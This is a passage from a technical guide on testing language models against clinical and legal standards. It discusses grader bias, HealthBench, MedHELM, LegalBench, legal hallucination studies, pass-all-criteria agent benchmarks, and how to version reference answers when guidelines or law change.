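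A comparison between two models can point in the wrong direction if the grader makes different mistakes with each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the share of good answers a grader passes minus the share of bad answers it passes, which was 0.75 for the tutor's old grader. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading a Qwen model's answers and only 0.09 when grading a Gemma model's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on one of them made the better model look worse. A team switching models therefore needs labelled answers from both.

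It is usually simpler to regrade the baseline's stored outputs, as after a change of harness. With the new grader, the tutor's old outputs also score about 89.5%, so the apparent gain disappears. Regrading doesn't show whether the new grader is any good, so its grades still need to be checked against people's.

People should also decide the doubtful cases, such as those where two graders disagree or one grader changes its verdict when asked again. This won't catch mistakes that the graders share. In Ferrara's sample, both graders labelled 26 answers as endorsing a stereotype, and the annotator disagreed with six of those labels. So reviewers should also check a random sample of the verdicts the graders agree on, and every failure or changed verdict on a critical case.

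## Testing against clinical standards

Code can check whether an answer contains the word "Paris", but deciding whether medical advice is acceptable takes clinical judgment. Suppose a public health-advice chatbot receives this message: "I'm 58 and my chest has felt tight for half an hour. Should I take an antacid?" Many differently worded replies would be acceptable, and a reply could be dangerous even if every sentence in it were true.

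A physician reviewing a chatbot's reply about chest pain would first compare it with current guidelines, which treat the user's symptoms as a possible heart attack. The right advice also depends on the patient's circumstances, because aspirin helps many people who are having a heart attack but can harm someone with an allergy or a bleeding ulcer. It depends on where the patient is, too, because the ambulance number varies by country and some places have no ambulance service. Because the situation is urgent, the reply should mention an ambulance early. If it explains five causes of chest pain first, the user may stop reading before reaching that advice.

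Physicians can also disagree for good reasons. For a week of mild back pain, one might suggest waiting and another an appointment. A test that accepts only one of these answers would report a regression whenever a new model suggested the other.

### Why exam scores fall short

The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now score about 99% on it. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* lists the benchmark as saturated.

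An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers. The person with chest pain has supplied two facts and may not know which others matter, so the chatbot has to decide whether to ask for more or send the person to hospital at once, and multiple-choice scores don't measure that decision. Some exam questions are also faulty. The 2026 survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* cites work by Google's Med-Gemini team, which found MedQA questions with missing information, wrong labels or ambiguous wording.

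Most researchers have nevertheless used exams. Bedi and colleagues cite a review in which 64% of evaluations of language models in health care focused on licensing exams and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test free-text replies. It contains 5,000 health conversations, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the next reply. GPT-4.1 then grades the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria in total.

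Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score for one conversation is:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

The overall score is the average across conversations, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. For the chest-pain message, a rubric in this style might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Asks about breathlessness, sweating or pain in the arm | +5 |
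| Explains that heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Suggests trying an antacid first | −8 |

A reply that does everything right except mention the ambulance scores 14 ÷ 24, or 58%. If it also suggests an antacid first, it scores 25%. The weights lower the scores of dangerous replies, but a score of 58% makes the first reply look mediocre, and most physicians would call it unacceptable.

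*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. On average, 11 models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. In one case, a patient on immunotherapy had signs of a dangerous lung inflammation. Every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps, yet the models still met an average of 27.6% of the case's criteria. *ClinConsensus* therefore adds a second score that gives no credit to a reply meeting fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria overall but scored only 32.9% on this second measure.

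Averages can also hide unreliable replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that HealthBench scores drop by a third when researchers measure worst-case performance. A patient usually sees one reply, which may be the bad one. If a model handles an emergency correctly 95% of the time, it has a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A team can run HealthBench in the Inspect harness with one command, `inspect eval inspect_evals/healthbench`. Inspect Evals also includes a harder version of the benchmark, a version limited to criteria that physicians agreed on, and a test of the grader. Teams whose HealthBench baselines were graded by GPT-4.1 will need a new grader before OpenAI shuts that model down in January 2027.

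### How often physicians agree

OpenAI asked physicians to grade some of the same replies as the model grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 resulting judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether a reply met one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

They marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce agreement about 65% of the time, and kappa is only about 0.36.

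GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians on macro F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but this doesn't make its grades correct. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 was stricter than physicians, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

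Borgohain and Mariathas found that some disagreement between physicians is avoidable, although OpenAI describes it as inherent in the exercise. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A team can therefore reduce disagreement by adding the patient's age, medication or location to a vague test case, but the gain will be small because these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some test cases should stay vague to check whether the chatbot asks for missing information.

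### Criticism of HealthBench and its successor

*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to medical evidence and not explaining why some criteria are worth more than others. A model could lose points for following a guideline that the physician who wrote the rubric overlooked.

Evidence from HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench that OpenAI released in April 2026, is fairly reassuring on the first point. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared 985 of the benchmark's clinical criteria with guidelines and found that 881 (89%) had support in a guideline, 67 had none, 28 contradicted one, and 9 concerned questions that the guideline itself left open. A language model did most of the sorting, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%. The check doesn't cover the original HealthBench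 or explain the weights in either version.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the original benchmark's consultations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. Over a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for advising a patient to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice, probably because different physicians had written the two criteria.

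Bedi and colleagues criticize HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, cautious replies and for testing only one reply at a time. In practice, a clinician using an assistant asks follow-up questions and corrects it. The preference for long replies also complicates comparisons with physicians. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench in 2025, but a physician who writes a short, adequate reply would miss many points.

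HealthBench Professional addresses part of this criticism. It uses tasks from clinicians' own conversations with chatbots, and its scoring adjusts for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that 190 physicians helped narrow 15,079 candidates to 525 tasks, each reviewed by at least three physicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built both the test and the model, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

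### MedHELM

MedHELM is a suite of medical benchmarks built on Stanford's HELM harness. Its developers began by drafting a list of 98 tasks that clinicians and hospital staff do. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed the draft and rated its coverage at 4.21 out of 5. The developers expanded the list to 121 tasks after receiving 107 comments.

The tasks fall into 22 subcategories and five broad categories. Bedi and colleagues found or created 37 benchmarks to cover them and tested nine models:

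| Category | Example of a task | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | Sorting patients' messages by urgency | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical notes | Writing up a visit | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | Listing possible diagnoses | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research | Analysing trial data | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | Assigning billing codes | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that models do best on communication and notes and worst on administration. The grading may explain part of that gap. Most of the administrative tests require an exact match, while a jury of three language models grades the notes, and such juries can give inflated marks. The jury's average marks for clarity ranged from 4.74 to 4.97 out of 5.

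The evidence for the jury is also limited. Its intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. This result, which Bedi and colleagues describe as beating clinician agreement, is based on 56 replies from two of the 13 benchmarks with free-text answers. The preprint, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes alone, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.31, compared with 0.46 among the clinicians.

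DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini led the published comparison, each winning 66% of pairings with other models. By February 5, 2026, GPT-5 led the public ranking with 70.3%, followed by o4-mini with 69.7%, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). These percentages depend on which other models are in the ranking, so a model's figure can fall when a stronger model is added. A team looking for regressions should compare scores on individual benchmarks instead.

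Fifteen of the suite's 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, and Bedi and colleagues did not systematically test whether models can identify when they are uncertain. Fourteen benchmarks use private data, which protects patients and keeps the questions out of training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM*, only authorised members of the organisation holding the data can reproduce those results. One of the public benchmarks, MedCalc-Bench, tests medical calculations. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in its calculators that affected the reference answers.

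MedHELM is still under development. PyPI lists it as a separate package, with version 0.8.0 uploaded in September 2026. The developers want to make it easier for hospitals to add private datasets and are considering whether to include HealthBench.

### Whether scores predict performance in practice

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to. If MedQA measures clinical skill, models that score higher on it should do better with real patients or records. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) argues that researchers should check this with data, as psychologists do for their tests. Its experiments with real clinical data found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

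The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half the papers discussed validity and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

Models that rank well on general benchmarks can rank lower on MedHELM. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the 86th percentile on general tests but in the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. The exact figures mean little because MedHELM has only nine models, so a change of a few places moves a model many percentiles. The drops are still a reason not to choose a medical model from a general ranking.

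Models can rank differently on different skills within one medical benchmark. In *JHealthBench-L*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest overall score (0.627, compared with 0.498 for GPT-6-Luna), but GPT-6-Luna came first on communication (0.835, compared with 0.664 for Claude Sonnet 5.5). A hospital that wants clear letters to patients and one that wants help with drug choices might reasonably pick different models.

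Newer tests are closer to clinical work. PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed*, gives agents 100 cases in a simulated patient record system. The agent has to find information, carry out actions and document them, and it passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with local clinicians in Kenya on 507 written primary care cases. Physicians graded the replies without knowing who had written them, and one criterion was whether the advice suited the setting.

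These tests are more realistic than exams, but they leave out real patients, who may forget to mention a symptom, misunderstand good advice or ignore it. To measure these effects, researchers have to observe what patients do after using the chatbot and compare it with what physicians would want them to do.

### Three missed emergencies

Suppose the team behind the health chatbot tests an update on 200 cases, of which 10 are emergencies:

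| Slice | Cases | Acceptable before | Acceptable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 10 | 10 (100%) | 7 (70%) |
| Everything else | 190 | 166 (87.4%) | 175 (92.1%) |
| All | 200 | 176 (88%) | 182 (91%) |

The average has risen by 3 points, although the chatbot now mishandles three emergencies that it used to handle correctly. Giving emergencies extra weight helps only a little. If each emergency counts four times, the score falls from 89.6% to 88.3%, and many teams would accept a drop that small.

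A significance test is also inconclusive. With three emergencies newly failing and none newly passing, the paired test gives *p* = 0.125 (0.5³). It would detect a decline only if at least five of the 10 failed, so a team that waited for statistical significance could release a chatbot that misses four of them.

Clinicians therefore have to set the limit. They might decide that if an emergency case that used to pass now fails, the release is blocked until a physician has read the reply. Reading the reply matters because not every failed criterion is dangerous. In one chest-pain case in *JHealthBench-L*, six replies failed the criterion for calling an ambulance because they left out the number, 119, although they included advice to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department.

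In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 25.8% of judgments about emergency referrals, more than on most other themes. A team should therefore let a case block a release only if several physicians independently reach the same verdict on it.

The team also needs cases that look alarming but are not emergencies. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would pass all 10 emergency cases, but it would also frighten healthy people and fill waiting rooms. Clinicians have to decide how many unnecessary referrals they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack.

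Passing all 10 cases is weak evidence of safety. Even if the cases are typical, the chatbot could fail up to 26% of similar emergencies (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 different cases with no failures.

Tests of how a model responds to mental-health crises also need criteria for each case. If a user writes that life isn't worth living, clinicians might require the reply to ask about immediate danger and give a local crisis line, and fail any reply that describes methods of suicide. Some cases should include several messages, because a person may reveal a suicide plan only gradually. A general score for accuracy and clarity is a poor substitute for these criteria. MedHELM includes a mental-health benchmark, but each of its rubrics covers a whole benchmark, and Bedi and colleagues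 acknowledge that rubrics for individual cases could work better.

### When the right answer depends on the country and the date

A stored reference answer can be wrong in another country even after a perfect translation. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine translation of their 79 HealthBench consultations with a version adapted by Japanese physicians. In the chest-pain case, the translated rubric required a Brazilian emergency number. When they tested 18 models three times each, none of the 54 replies met this criterion, but 48 met the adapted one, which required Japan's emergency number, 119.

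The translated rubric also deducted points from replies that didn't tell the patient to take aspirin. One reply from Claude Opus 5.5, which told the user to call 119 and not to drive, scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one.

This was barely visible in the averages. Across all models, the average score was only 0.027 higher on the adapted version, and the ranking stayed much the same. To isolate the effect of the rubrics, the researchers used both versions to grade the same replies to the same conversations. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of the unchanged criteria when they were regraded.

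Adapting HealthBench for Japan requires more than replacing names. One case concerned a cough syrup whose Japanese version has different ingredients. If the researchers had changed only the name, the rubric would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese syrup. Language models wrote most of the first drafts of the criteria, and specialists accepted 80.7% of those proposed. Reviewers later found five criteria that still relied on foreign assumptions. Some of these looked local because they contained a Japanese name, but one described a service that did not exist in Japan.

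Guidelines also change. Suppose a new guideline lowers the target blood pressure for a group of patients from 140 to 130, but the reference answer still says 140. A newer model that answers 130 will fail the case, and the suite will report a regression even though the advice has improved. More dangerously, a model that keeps giving the outdated advice will keep passing.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) recommends that benchmark developers name the guidelines or other authorities they rely on. A regression suite needs this for each test case, along with the edition, the country and the date of the last review. A record might look like this:

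```
case: bp-017
country: Japan
authority: national hypertension guideline, 2025 edition
last_reviewed: 2026-11-10
reviewer: cardiologist
review_again: new edition, or after 12 months
```

When a guideline changes, the team can find every affected case and have a clinician revise it, then regrade the baseline as it would after any other change to the test. If hospitals adopt the new guideline at different times, a clinician has to decide whether to accept both the old and new answers for a while, and when the old one should start to fail.

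## Testing against legal standards

Correct legal answers depend on place and date even more than correct medical answers do. Suppose a user asks a legal-information chatbot in the US, "I've left my job, and my contract bans me from working for a competitor for a year. Can my old employer enforce that?" The answer is almost always no in California but often yes in Florida, so the chatbot needs to ask where the user works, or at least explain why the location matters.

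The date matters because the law can change within months. In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have banned most noncompete clauses, and in August a federal court struck it down before it took effect. A model that learned from news reports about the ban might tell the user that the clause is void everywhere.

A lawyer reviewing the reply would also check that the statutes and court decisions it relies on exist, support the claim and are still good law. The reply must then apply them to the user's facts, such as the type of job and the wording of the clause. If the state's courts decide these disputes case by case, a confident prediction is a mistake, even if it later turns out to be right.

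### A correct answer and a lawyer's duties

Lawyers who use AI have duties that go beyond getting a correct answer. The American Bar Association (ABA) sets them out in its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and most US states have adopted a version of these. In July 2024 the ABA published guidance on how they apply to generative AI, which UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* summarises. A lawyer can breach several of these duties even when the AI's answer is right:

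| Duty | Words of the Model Rules | A breach despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (Rule 1.1) | "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation" | Filing the answer in court without understanding it |
| Confidentiality (Rule 1.6) | "reasonable efforts to prevent the inadvertent or unauthorized disclosure" of client information | Pasting a client's secrets into an unsecured chatbot |
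| Supervision (Rule 5.3) | Assistants' conduct must be "compatible with the professional obligations of the lawyer" | Letting an assistant send out AI-written advice that no lawyer has read |

A harness can test whether an assistant's answers are correct, along with some features that help lawyers meet their duties, such as keeping one client's documents out of work for another. It can't test whether a lawyer read the cited cases before filing. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report on legal research tools by the AI testing company Vals AI, mentions more than 370 known court submissions in which AI had introduced false citations or faulty legal analysis.

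### LegalBench

Lawyers helped write one of the first large legal benchmarks for language models. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) began *LegalBench* with 44 tasks and invited lawyers to contribute more. A year later, it had 162 tasks (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023). The team adapted some from existing datasets, and legal scholars wrote others for the project or supplied them from unpublished research.

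The project borrowed its structure from IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), a method that American law students learn. Guha and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company with headquarters in California, a factory in Florida and most of its sales in Texas. The issue is where the company has its principal place of business. The rule, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that this is the place from which senior officers run the company. The application is that the officers work in California, and the conclusion is that the company's principal place of business is there.

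LegalBench tests these four steps separately and adds two other skills:

| Type of reasoning | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does this post on a legal advice forum raise a question about welfare benefits? |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court? |
| Rule-application | Explain which body of law governs a contract to sell a bicycle. |
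| Rule-conclusion | Name the body of law that governs that contract. |
| Interpretation | Does this clause let one company inspect the other's records? |
| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a court's opinion define a term? |

Graders marked rule-application answers separately for making no errors and for containing analysis. For a contract to sell a bicycle, "The law on sales of goods governs this contract" is correct, but to earn the mark for analysis the model also had to say that a bicycle is a good.

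Nearly three quarters of the tasks in LegalBench involve interpretation, mostly of contracts, and most of the law it covers is American. Guha and colleagues also left out questions on which "reasonable minds may differ", so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle unsettled law.

Claude Fable 5 came first in Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking of October 13, 2026, with 88.6%. The top 25 models scored within 3.5 points of one another, so the benchmark now barely separates strong models, but it can still reveal a decline. GPT-5.2 scored 82.8%, compared with 86.0% for the older GPT-5, though the settings may have differed.

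### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Most LegalBench tasks supply the text that the model needs, but a lawyer doing research has to find the relevant text. Several companies sell tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. In 2024, some of these companies advertised that this method avoided or even eliminated hallucinations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools and GPT-4 with 202 questions:

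- 80 on general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 on differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law
- 30 on simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion
- 22 that contained a false premise

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, publicly registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't choose the ones that made the tools look worst. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader graded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% (a kappa of 0.77).

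An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

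GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than any of them.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, but largely because Ask Practical Law AI often doesn't answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. A regression suite should therefore track incomplete answers too, because otherwise an update that makes a tool refuse more questions will look like an improvement in accuracy.

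Answer length also affects the failure rate, because one false statement is enough to fail an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so Westlaw's had more chances to include a false statement.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

Many of these hallucinations cited real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. In another answer, it attributed a policy to a court that was only describing an announcement by the defendant, a games company. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned it.

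A program can confirm that a cited case exists by looking it up in a database. To decide whether the case supports the claim, a grader has to read it and check whether the court or one of the parties made the statement, whether the statement was part of the decision, whether a higher court has since overruled the decision, and whether it applies in the user's jurisdiction. Magesh and colleagues argue that citing a real case that doesn't support the claim may be more dangerous than citing an invented one, because the error is harder to spot.

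Checking only the citations would also miss some errors. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law but left the claims in place. A grader therefore also needs to check important statements that have no citation.

Hallucinations in different tools can need different repairs. In Lexis+ AI, poor search results contributed to 47% of hallucinations and reasoning errors to 28%. In Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%. Lexis+ AI might therefore benefit more from better search, and Westlaw's tool from a different model. The researchers could only infer these causes from the documents each tool displayed, but a team testing its own application can save the search results in the run log and check them directly.

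### The vendors' objections and later tests

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. After publication, a spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't designed for and that Westlaw's was the right tool. *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (LawNext, 2024) describes the extended study, for which Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access. Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

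Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters replied that the company's own tests, which used hundreds of realistic questions, showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

That objection has some force, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose and don't claim that their rates apply to everyday use. But the 80 general research questions are fairly ordinary, and hallucination rates on those were high too. Dahn didn't publish the company's questions or grades, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

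In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis objected to the definition, explaining that it promises only that its linked citations are free of hallucinations. It added that it had since released an improved version. By the company's standard, a link to a real case passes even if the case contradicts the answer. A lawyer who relies on the answer needs the stricter definition.

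Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) gave the same range of 17% to 33% when they published the paper the following year, so those figures still describe products from spring 2024. The closest later test is the Vals AI report, for which law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the replies without knowing who had produced them. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

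Four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The lawyers' shorter answers sometimes left out points that the reference answers required, so part of the gap may reflect style. On accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the three specialist legal tools. The specialist tools scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources. Scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions.

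The Vals AI report doesn't settle the dispute over Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the products' makers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, didn't take part, and a third large company, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals AI allows such withdrawals, which probably raises the published scores, since companies that expect a poor result have the most reason to withdraw. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

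### From questions to whole assignments

Newer benchmarks test work that takes a lawyer longer than answering a question. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 legal tasks from people with law degrees, who based them on questions from their own work or from clients. Each task has 10 to 30 weighted criteria and is scored with the formula HealthBench uses. The criteria cover areas including legal accuracy, the application of law to the facts, procedure and the handling of uncertainty.

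The best models scored 0.50 across all the legal tasks and 0.37 on the hardest 250. The second score is low partly because the researchers chose those 250 tasks based on where these models did badly. Web search raised o3's score on the hard tasks from 0.352 to 0.398 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255.

PRBench used the model o4-mini as its grader. On a sample of 101 legal and financial tasks, o4-mini's agreement with experts (kappa) was 0.60, about the same as the 0.59 between two experts. OpenAI has since shut o4-mini down, so anyone running PRBench now needs a different grader.

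Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, went further by testing complete assignments. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks based on the work that law firms give to junior lawyers. In one, an agent must search the files from a fictional $458 million takeover, find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect, and write a memo for the board. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria.

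The agent passes only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a memo that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because one of the missing risks could change the terms of the deal. Requiring the agent to meet every criterion avoids the weakness of average scores in medical rubrics.

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen et al., May 2026) reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of a private set of tasks. By November 19, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.1%, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. Part of the rise may come from Vals AI's improvements to the harness and Harvey's corrections to the private tasks.

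Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of individual criteria but passed only 27% of tasks, because passing a task requires meeting all its criteria. The public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If the private ones are similar, an agent whose failures were spread at random would pass only about 10% of tasks at that rate (0.963⁶⁰), so Argon's failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

Requiring a perfect result also makes mistakes in the rubric more serious. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet. These would have lowered every model's average score slightly, but under this rule they could have made up to 17 of the 120 private tasks impossible to pass. A team that uses the rule in a regression suite should record the result for each criterion, to see whether a new failure comes from one small omission or a dozen serious ones.

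Lawyers wrote the criteria, but Vals AI used two models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the grading. Self-preference doesn't seem to have decided the ranking, since no OpenAI or Anthropic model placed in the top 11. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes another version of the benchmark, also with 120 private tasks. Vals AI warns that its results aren't comparable with that version's.

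### A reference answer that expired

For 40 years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* required US federal courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what such a statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view.

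Suppose a team wrote 40 test cases on administrative law in 2023, and six of them depend on *Chevron*. The old model learned the old rule, and the new model knows about the change:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the other 34 cases | 30 | 32 |
| Correct on the six *Chevron* cases, by the 2023 answers | 6 | 0 |
| **Score with the 2023 answers** | **36 (90%)** | **32 (80%)** |
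| Correct on the six *Chevron* cases, by current law | 0 | 6 |
| **Score with current answers** | **30 (75%)** | **38 (95%)** |

The frozen suite reports a 10-point regression, when the new model is really 20 points better.

Published research can become outdated just as quickly. Magesh and colleagues counted one answer from Ask Practical Law AI as a hallucination. It said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers three southern states. The federal appeals court there had struck down the relevant law, according to the source the tool cited. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on June 21, 2024, less than three weeks after the preprint's date. The answer is now broadly right, although the cited source still doesn't support it.

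The remedy is the same kind of record as for clinical guidelines, with added fields for the date of the law:

```
case: admin-014, version 2
question: Must a federal court accept an agency's reasonable
  reading of an ambiguous statute?
answer: No. The court must decide for itself what the statute means.
jurisdiction: United States, federal courts
law_as_of: 2026-12-01
in_force_since: 2024-06-28
source: Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, 603 U.S. 369 (2024)
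last_reviewed: 2026-12-01, by an administrative lawyer
review_again: 2027-06-01, or when a court questions the source
```

The jurisdiction field matters because *Loper Bright* binds federal courts, while states have their own rules on whether their courts defer to state agencies. The date of the law and the date of the review are separate because a question may be about the past. The answer to "Did federal courts defer to agencies in 2019?" is still yes, which makes the question useful to run alongside the case above. A model that answers no to both is wrongly applying the new rule to the past.

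The team can check the source field with a citator, a service in legal databases that flags overruled decisions. A lawyer still needs to review each flagged case, because a flag in Westlaw means that at least one point in the case is no longer good law, and the test may depend on a different point. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, it left standing its earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron* to find particular agency actions lawful. A grader that failed every answer citing one of those decisions would introduce a new error.

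### When more than one answer is acceptable

Lawyers, like physicians, can disagree for good reasons, and grading against a single reference answer penalises those who disagree with its author. Vals AI gives the example of a LegalBench question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The reference answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model named Rule 5, which covers later documents, and added that Rule 4 applies to the summons that starts a case. The grader marked this answer wrong. Vals AI acknowledges that both rules deal with notice, so a better question would have specified which kind.

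Rewording doesn't help when the law itself is unsettled. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an employer may have to change a disabled employee's shifts to make commuting easier. For a user in a region where the appeals court hasn't decided, the test case could list both positions:

```
accept_either:
  - the employer may have to (Colwell v. Rite Aid, 3rd Circuit, 2010)
  - the employer does not have to (Regan v. Faurecia, 6th Circuit, 2012)
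require:
  - explains that appeals courts disagree
  - applies the chosen position to the user's facts
fail_if: presents either position as settled law in this region
```

Two replies that predict opposite outcomes can both pass, so the grader should also record which position each reply takes. If an update changes a model's answers from mostly favouring employees to mostly favouring employers, no case will change between pass and fail, but the team would want to know.

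The list of accepted positions has to come from lawyers, and a second lawyer should check it. When independent experts reviewed PRBench's criteria, they accepted 93.9%. A typical legal task in PRBench has 17 criteria, so at that rate about one per task would be open to dispute.

Graders also shouldn't reward uncertainty for its own sake. If the same employee worked in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit, a reply describing the question as open would be wrong because of *Regan*. Lexis+ AI made this kind of mistake in the Stanford study. It described the test for a type of retaliation claim as undecided in the Eleventh Circuit and cited *Lapham v. Walgreen* as one view among several, although *Lapham* was that court's own recent decision and controlled the question.

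## Building a professional test suite on a shared harness

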